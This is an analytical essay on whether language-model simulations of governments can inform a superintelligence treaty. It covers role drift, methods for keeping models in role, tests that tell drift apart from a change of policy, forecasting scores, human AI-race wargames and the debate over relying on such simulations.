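Role drift has two likely causes. First, a language model generates each word based on all the text so far, and the role prompt becomes a smaller share of that text as the simulation goes on. If the role prompt and the briefing are 500 words each and every turn adds 1,000, the role prompt falls from half of the text at the start to about 2 per cent after 20 turns. Developers train models to give instructions special weight, so the prompt's influence doesn't depend only on its length, but it competes with more and more text. Second, the model wrote much of that text itself. If a simulated Beijing has been polite for ten turns, the most natural continuation is another polite turn.

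The other cause is post-training, which trains one manner of speaking much more heavily than any other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, when no human is in the conversation, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most. This could apply directly to simulated governments, which usually talk only to other models.

The paper also summarises older measurements. In 2024, Li and colleagues had copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other and found that they drifted significantly from their assigned characters within eight rounds. Another group found that year that instructions to debate made characters less stable when several models interacted. The second result matters for simulated treaty negotiations, which are debates between several models, but both results come from models that are now very old.

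More recently, however, Lu and colleagues, who found the line running from the Assistant persona to characters such as bards and ghosts, also tracked three models along it during conversations. The models drifted away from the Assistant, especially when users were in emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. They stayed close to it during coding and other bounded tasks. The researchers conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its default persona.

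Drift doesn't always lead back to the helpful Assistant. Spending eight turns editing clauses about chip inspections is much like ordinary office work, so a model playing a negotiator may stay near its default. A model playing a leader who faces a coup and makes speeches about national survival may move away from it. When Lu and colleagues artificially pushed the models far from the Assistant, the models often became mystical and theatrical, which doesn't resemble a government well either. Nobody seems to have measured how a model moves along this line while it plays a state.

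A model's description of its own role can be a misleading measure of drift. *Stable Personas* (2026) gave models personas with different levels of ADHD symptoms and tracked them through long conversations. The models' self-descriptions stayed almost constant, but observer ratings of their behaviour fell by 3.5 points for the strong personas and 2.4 for the moderate ones.

An observer can also make the reverse mistake and see role drift that hasn't happened. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their interviews at five points in each story, the typical change in score was zero for all six models, so the characters hadn't faded. Yet the stories became flatter and cooler than the originals, because the models had been too cautious from their first decisions onwards and the effect added up.

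### Keeping a model in role

The simplest remedy for drift is to repeat the role prompt. The software in Rivera and colleagues' game restated every nation's description on every turn, which makes drift a less likely explanation for the escalation they saw. Payne's software instead limited the history, showing each leader the opponent's last five signals and actions, plus a separate memory of major betrayals that faded by about 15 per cent per turn. This keeps the text short, but it means the designer decides how long a betrayal affects a government's choices.

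Developers can also intervene in the model. Lu and colleagues tested activation capping, which monitors the model's position on the line between the Assistant and other characters and pulls it back whenever it leaves a normal range. This reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable. But the method as published holds a model near the Assistant, which a planner simulating a hostile state wants to avoid. The same method could in principle hold a model near an assigned role, but it needs access to the model's internal activity, which users of most commercial models don't have.

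*Persona-Pruner* (2026) cuts a general model down to a smaller one specialised in a single character. In ten-turn conversations with GPT-4o, the specialised models stayed in character more consistently than the alternatives, most of which tended to decline. The same method could probably help a model stay in character as the Chinese government. But it would preserve any stereotype in the portrayal just as reliably, so someone would have to check the portrayal first.

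A simulated government can also be too consistent. Real governments change course after elections, disasters, new intelligence and good offers. A simulated Beijing is useless if it refuses inspectors in the first turn and still refuses them in the twentieth, after Washington has offered everything Beijing asked for.

### Telling drift from a change of policy

Suppose that Beijing refuses to admit inspectors to a data centre in the first turn but admits them in the eighth, after Washington has offered access to advanced chips. If the offer changed Beijing's decision, the planner has learned something about how the simulated state responds to incentives. If the model has only become more agreeable over the turns, it would have made the same concession without the offer. The low agreement between students and models in the second round of the study by Solopova and colleagues raises the same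 doubt, and a score taken at the end of a round can't resolve it.

One part of a test is to question the model at fixed points, such as before the game and after turns four, eight and twelve. The questions should go to a copy of the game so that neither they nor the answers enter the real history. *SPASM* (2026) does this with characters in conversations. Before each turn, it repeats the initial questions in a copy and measures how much the meaning of the answers has changed. But a sensible change of policy would increase this measure, as would drift from the role.

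It would therefore help to ask separately about aims and positions. The answer to "What does China most want to protect in these talks?" should stay much the same throughout, unless something dramatic has happened. The answer to "Would China admit inspectors to this site?" may change after a good offer. If the position changes but the aims don't, and the model can explain how the new position serves those aims, a change of policy is more likely. If the aims are also replaced by a general wish for cooperation, drift is more likely. Zhang and colleagues asked each question in two wordings, which guards against reading too much into one phrase.

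Since self-descriptions can stay stable while behaviour changes, the planner also needs to test the decision. The software can save the complete state of the game before every turn, and the planner can then return to the eighth turn and replay it many times in different versions. With 50 replays of each version, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the eighth turn | Beijing admits inspectors, if the role has drifted | Beijing admits inspectors, if policy has changed |
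|---|---|---|
| Exactly as it was | 35 | 35 |
| With the role prompt repeated just before the decision | 12 | 34 |
| With a short, neutral summary in place of the long history | 13 | 33 |
| With the offer of chips removed from the history | 33 | 10 |

Repeating the role prompt or shortening the history should undo drift, because either change makes the role prominent again. Neither should undo a decision the model made because of the offer, since the offer is still there. Removing the offer should undo that decision but not the drift.

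Each version has weaknesses. A role prompt that stresses sovereignty could push Beijing back into refusal just by coming last, even if the offer was a good reason to accept. A summary might leave out a promise that mattered. A diagnosis of drift is more credible if both versions bring back the refusal. Removing the offer also means removing every later reference to it, or the model will be responding to an incoherent history.

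Another control is to play eight turns of routine business, such as letters about meeting dates, and then ask for the inspections again. If Beijing softens anyway, the length of the game is enough to explain it. All the replays need the same model version as the original game, because an update could itself change the result.

In many real cases, the change will be due partly to the offer and partly to drift. Before the game, the designer should therefore write down which events would and wouldn't justify a new position.

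## Governments facing choices without precedent

A model can stay in role for twenty turns and still be wrong about how the government it plays would act. Only comparing its choices with real decisions would show the error. Governments have a long record of decisions on ordinary matters, but no record of deciding whether to limit superintelligence.

### Thirty years of Security Council votes

The fullest comparison with that record is *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025). Liang, Yang and colleagues collected the UN Security Council's draft resolutions, votes and speeches from 1994 to 2024. They asked models to pick a draft's likely co-sponsor, vote on it as a named country, predict whether the Council would adopt it, and write the country's speech after the vote.

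GPT-4o, now an old model, picked the right co-sponsor 73 per cent of the time from two candidates and 46 per cent from five. Guessing would have scored 50 and 20 per cent, so its choices reflected some knowledge of which countries work together.

The voting results are harder to interpret, because 17,020 of the 17,430 votes were in favour. A model that always voted yes would be right 97.6 per cent of the time without knowing anything about any country. Liang and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of vote equal weight:

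balanced accuracy = (share of yes votes right + share of no votes right + share of abstentions right) ÷ 3

Always voting yes scores 0.33 on this measure. GPT-4o scored 0.68, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.70. (The paper's main text swaps the scores for voting and adoption. These figures follow its appendix, which fits the number of possible answers in each task.)

The collection contains only 16 votes against. Russia alone has vetoed more drafts than that since 1994, so the data must omit most vetoed drafts, even though vetoes are the refusals a planner would most want to predict.

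A model can also score higher on known outcomes because it remembers them from training. To check for this, Liang and colleagues split the votes at GPT-4o's training cutoff in October 2023. Its balanced accuracy was 0.675 before the cutoff and 0.528 after it. The drop may reflect memory, but a few errors could also produce it, because a third of the score depends on the handful of "no" votes. If four of those votes fell after the cutoff, two extra mistakes on them would lower the score by 0.17, more than the whole drop.

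Predictions of whether a draft would be adopted didn't get worse after the training cutoff, so memory can't fully explain their accuracy. This task includes 98 drafts that failed, and GPT-4o correctly predicted about two-thirds of the failures in the test set. When given each draft's date, it predicted 81 per cent. The date may have supplied useful context or made some of the votes easier to recall.

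GPT-4o was worse at voting on drafts by Western states (0.54) than on other drafts (0.69). This makes it less useful for predicting reactions to an American draft, though the comparison may also depend on very few votes.

Even a perfect score would be little evidence of how well a model could simulate negotiations over a first treaty on superintelligence. Council members revise a draft in private before they vote, so most of the bargaining is over by then. Most votes also concern familiar subjects such as peacekeeping and sanctions, on which each country has a long record. A planner with the MIRI draft is at the start of the bargaining and has no such record.

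### Five precedents, five answers

The precedents that a model might draw on for a superintelligence treaty lead to quite different answers:

| Precedent | What it suggests | Simulated Beijing's likely answer to the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| American–Soviet arms control | Rough equals accept limits. China has stayed out of American–Russian nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. | Refuse until the United States has given up its lead |
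| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | China joined in 1992 as one of five recognised nuclear powers. | Accept, because China gets a founding seat and a veto |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | China ratified it in 1997, although it allows challenge inspections. | Accept in principle, then bargain over what inspectors can see |
| Trade disputes | Each side trades its own restrictions for the other's, in short truces. | Offer a one-year pause in exchange for advanced chips |
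| Fiction | Rivals unite against the machine, or one of them has a secret laboratory. | Sign after a disaster, or sign and cheat |

The first four answers all have some basis in what China has done, so any of them could convince a reader. Choosing between them depends on which features of AI matter most. The arms-control precedent fits best if the most important feature is that one side leads. If the main issue is that inspectors would have to enter commercial sites, the chemical weapons treaty is closer, since it covers civilian chemical plants. The trade precedent relies on either side being able to reverse its concessions later, which may not be possible if a rival builds superintelligence during a lapse in the agreement.

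A planner can test how much the choice of precedent affects a model by running the same game six times, once with each precedent in the briefing and once with none. If the answer changes to match the precedent in the briefing, the simulated Beijing has no settled position. If the model nearly always cites American–Soviet arms control when the briefing contains no precedent, that suggests Western-centric framing, and a China specialist could say which precedents officials in Beijing cite in their own writing.

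### Autumn 2026

Real governments made some decisions about AI risk in late 2026, and these are a better test of role-playing models than old UN votes. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Two days later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the administration was open to discussing shared risks with China. Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that talks that weekend produced a proposal for a system to flag AI incidents that threaten national security.

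Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count. On 29 September, Trump signed voluntary commitments with AI companies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter, and on 4 October the *Washington Examiner* reported a new AI task force.

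In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

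The US government opened a dialogue, kept its AI programme at full speed and tightened chip controls. A model playing Washington would probably have refused the talks if it had taken the "hoax" remark as settled policy. If it had instead taken the talks as a change of heart, it might have gone on to offer limits on training, so neither reading would have produced the actual policy.

These events also leave open which precedent is right. Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which supports the nuclear analogy. But the meetings look much more like trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed the September talks within consultations on economic and trade issues, and the Shenzhen meeting covered tariffs and farm purchases as well as AI.

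### How to score a sealed simulation

A planner could have tested a simulation on these events by sealing its predictions in mid-September. The procedure is simple:

1. Choose model versions whose training ended before the events, and turn off web search.
2. Write a briefing that contains only what was public on the chosen date.
3. Write questions with deadlines, and specify which documents will settle them.
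4. Run many games with several models, and record how often each event occurs.
5. Deposit everything with a third party before the first event, so that nobody can change it later.

The planner can then score every prediction with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. In this example, the outcomes are real but the forecasts are invented:

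| Question, sealed on 15 September | Outcome | Share of simulated games | Same model, asked directly | "Nothing will change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the two countries agree on an AI incident channel by 30 September? | Yes | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Will they agree on a binding limit on AI training by 30 November? | No | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Will Washington tighten chip export limits by 30 November? | Yes | 20% | 60% | 10% |
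| Brier score | | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

The simulation does much better than assuming that nothing will change, but slightly worse than answering 50 per cent every time. The most important comparison is with the column for the model asked directly, where the planner asks for a probability without a role prompt or a game. Asking directly works better here, so the role-play has made the forecast worse.

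Three questions are far too few to show anything, particularly when they all concern the same relationship over the same two months. With several dozen, the planner could also correct the simulation's percentages. If events that occur in 80 per cent of games happen only 40 per cent of the time in reality, the planner should treat the next forecast of 80 per cent as about 40 per cent.

Questions with clear answers are hard to write when governments describe the same agreement differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the September agreement. The White House said that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026", so a meeting in late October would have satisfied only the American version. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super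 intelligence", but the Chinese text still used the term AI, so a question about whether Beijing had accepted Trump's new term would have had two official answers.

Officials can disagree with their own government. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes the US Trade Representative as saying the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments", but the White House fact sheet listed the dialogue and the channel.

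Vague statements pose the opposite problem. After the summit, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). A model playing the Chinese foreign ministry could easily produce that phrase whether Beijing meant to slow its laboratories or speed them up. The UN speeches have the same weakness. The best models came fairly close to their meaning, but the researchers had already told the models how the country voted.

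It is too late to seal predictions about September. An older model could still role-play the events with search turned off, but whoever writes its briefing now knows what happened and may include a detail that reveals the outcome. It would be better to predict events that are still undecided, such as whether the trade truce that expires in January 2027 will survive, or whether the two governments will publish a list of incidents that call for a warning. Whether anyone has used the channel would be a poor question, because both governments might keep its use secret.

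Good scores on such questions would be useful but limited evidence. A dialogue requires little of either side, and either can leave it, whereas the MIRI draft would stop the largest training runs in both countries. A model might predict small steps well because governments take them routinely, and this would reveal little about whether it could predict a step that requires a major sacrifice.

### Forty-three games with people

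Human players have already explored some of these choices. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise in which people play the United States, China and AI companies racing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Human players face similar questions in RAND's Day After AGI series and the AI Futures Project's exercise.

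In *Intelligence Rising*, cooperation was hard and usually came only when governments imposed it. Even after players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they had difficulty trusting one another, and deception was common. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events. When one bloc was about to win, the losing side often used military action to stop it from deploying its AI.

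Three senior facilitators recalled these patterns with help from an independent interviewer, and the summary describes their frequency with words like "often" and "common" rather than the numbers a planner would want. The exercise is also partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its players may have been readier than real ministers to treat AI as a danger. A model would be too if its briefing stated MIRI's beliefs as facts.

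The human players had no precedent either, and they had trouble even with much more familiar roles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even US citizens were not good at switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. That gives good reason to doubt Americans' portrayals of the Chinese leadership.

Human games offer more than debriefs and a wider range of behaviour. Players have to deceive someone sitting across the table, and the facilitators also learned from running the games. After 43 games, they came to see a treaty guarantee of autonomy for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to a good outcome.

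That last idea is relevant to the MIRI draft, whose enforcement article permits targeted military action as a last resort. A planner could add a guarantee of autonomy to the draft and see whether simulated governments became more willing to sign. If they did, it would be worth asking real Chinese experts whether Beijing would believe the guarantee.

It would also be useful to have models play *Intelligence Rising* under the same rules. If the models kept agreements that human players usually broke, planners would have reason to distrust any treaty that looked stable in a game between models.

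### Who in China would have to comply?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that China was generally more consistent and rational than the United States about reducing risk, and that nationalising AI companies was easier in China. This may be accurate, but players who know a lot about American elections and little about Chinese politics will also give the United States many more ways to go wrong. A model could easily do the same if its role prompt describes China as a single actor.

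A provincial data centre in China might hide a cluster of 200 advanced chips that should have moved to a monitored facility under the MIRI draft. The provincial government may have attracted the data centre with cheap land and power, and may not want to lose it. The company operating the cluster might register the chips as fourteen small clusters that each fall below the limit, or move its training to rented computers abroad. The regulator is supposed to catch this, but it answers to a leadership that wants China to lead in AI, so it may hesitate to report a favoured company.

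Washington then inquires, and Beijing has five days to respond. If one character plays China, it knows about the chips and has to choose between confessing and lying. In the more detailed version, the central government may not know, and five days may not be enough to get the truth from a province and a company that both have reasons to hide it. The delay would look like deception to Washington even if the Chinese leadership was acting in good faith.

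If the main danger is a government that lies, the treaty needs surprise inspections. If Beijing often won't know what is happening in its own provinces, the treaty also needs a longer deadline, protection for people who report violations, and a way for a government to admit a violation without being treated as the violator.

A designer can represent this by giving the central government, the province, the regulator and the company separate information and separate duties. Each extra actor requires more guesses, so only those that could change the answer to a specific clause are worth adding. A specialist on Chinese regulation should check whether the guesses are reasonable. The American side should also be divided into separate actors. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that elections disrupted long-term American strategy, and a simulated American government without Congress, courts or a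 next president would look far more reliable as a treaty partner than the real one.

### The dispute over use

Researchers disagree about whether planners should use these simulations at all, given how little anyone has tested them. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records of research on AI and related subjects, mostly by title and abstract. They found 12 papers that evaluated AI on foreign policy, seven of which used strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. The count is probably a little low, since it leaves out the UN benchmark and the first foreign-policy benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, both of which Pozniak and Sania cite. Governments may also have done secret tests. But even a few dozen papers would be very little for a use with such high stakes.

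They give several reasons why it is hard to test models on foreign policy. The possible moves are unlimited, and negotiators can even dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules. States hide and misrepresent what they want, so there is often no agreed right answer to compare a model's answer with. Governments also pursue security, legitimacy, economic gain and political survival at once, so defining success is partly a political decision.

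Matlin (2026), in *Position*, goes further and argues that no wargame with language models should inform planning or policy without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and "auditable" means that others can check it. Until then, the proper use of such games is to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions. Matlin lists five ways in which the games can fail, which might look like this in a treaty game:

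- **Decision laundering:** an official who already opposes the treaty cites Beijing's simulated refusals as independent analysis.
- **Adjudication opacity:** nobody can work out why the inspectors missed the hidden cluster.
- **Role collapse:** Washington and Beijing end up reasoning like the same helpful assistant.
- **Escalation through adjudication:** the adjudicator describes a late reply as a breach, and the players retaliate.
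- **Failure of strategic imagination:** nobody proposes anything that earlier treaties didn't contain.

There is good reason to expect safety cases for simulations with language models, even though human exercises don't come with them. People are unlikely to mistake one afternoon with a few dozen participants for a measurement, but "Beijing refused in 83 of 100 games" sounds like one. The simulations are also easy to repeat, which makes the first failure on Matlin's list much easier, because an official can keep changing the prompt until the number looks right.

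The demand seems too strict for a planner who only wants to find weak points in the draft, since anyone can read a clause and check whether the loophole is there.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever handle matrix wargames, which are free-form, as an expert does. Cohen argues that human players help a game resemble real decisions because they have grudges, preferences and a concern for survival. They also forget things, while a model draws on more information than any official has. Cohen adds that good wargames examine how people reach decisions more than who wins, and doubts that a model could be trusted to keep the discussions confidential.

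Some of these objections are weaker than others. A designer can write a grudge into a role prompt or delete part of a model's memory, and an expert who plays Xi Jinping in a seminar room isn't fighting for survival either. Models have also improved quickly, which makes a claim about what they can "ever" do less convincing. The point about information is harder to answer, because a real official might have to respond to an inspection request without having read the treaty's history, and a model can't easily set aside what it learned in training. Cohen's point about process also holds even if models become excellent players, because officials would learn more from taking part in an exercise than from reading a transcript.

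Kenneth Payne, who ran the nuclear crisis games, is more optimistic. He considers simulation a powerful tool for strategic analysis if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. RUSI similarly sees AI's main effect on nuclear strategy as helping people think differently about escalation and bargaining. Calibration is a sensible condition, but a superintelligence treaty has no precedent to calibrate against, and comparing a model with leaders in past nuclear crises can show only that it handles older problems as humans do.

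Pozniak and Sania have a more modest proposal, which is to divide foreign-policy work into small tasks that experts can check, such as mapping who has to approve a decision, listing options or reviewing the wording of a draft, and to return responsibility to a human official at each step. The two September announcements would have made a good exercise. A model could have listed every difference between the American and Chinese texts, including that one said "by" November and the other "in" November, and a diplomat could have checked the list in a few minutes and decided which differences mattered.
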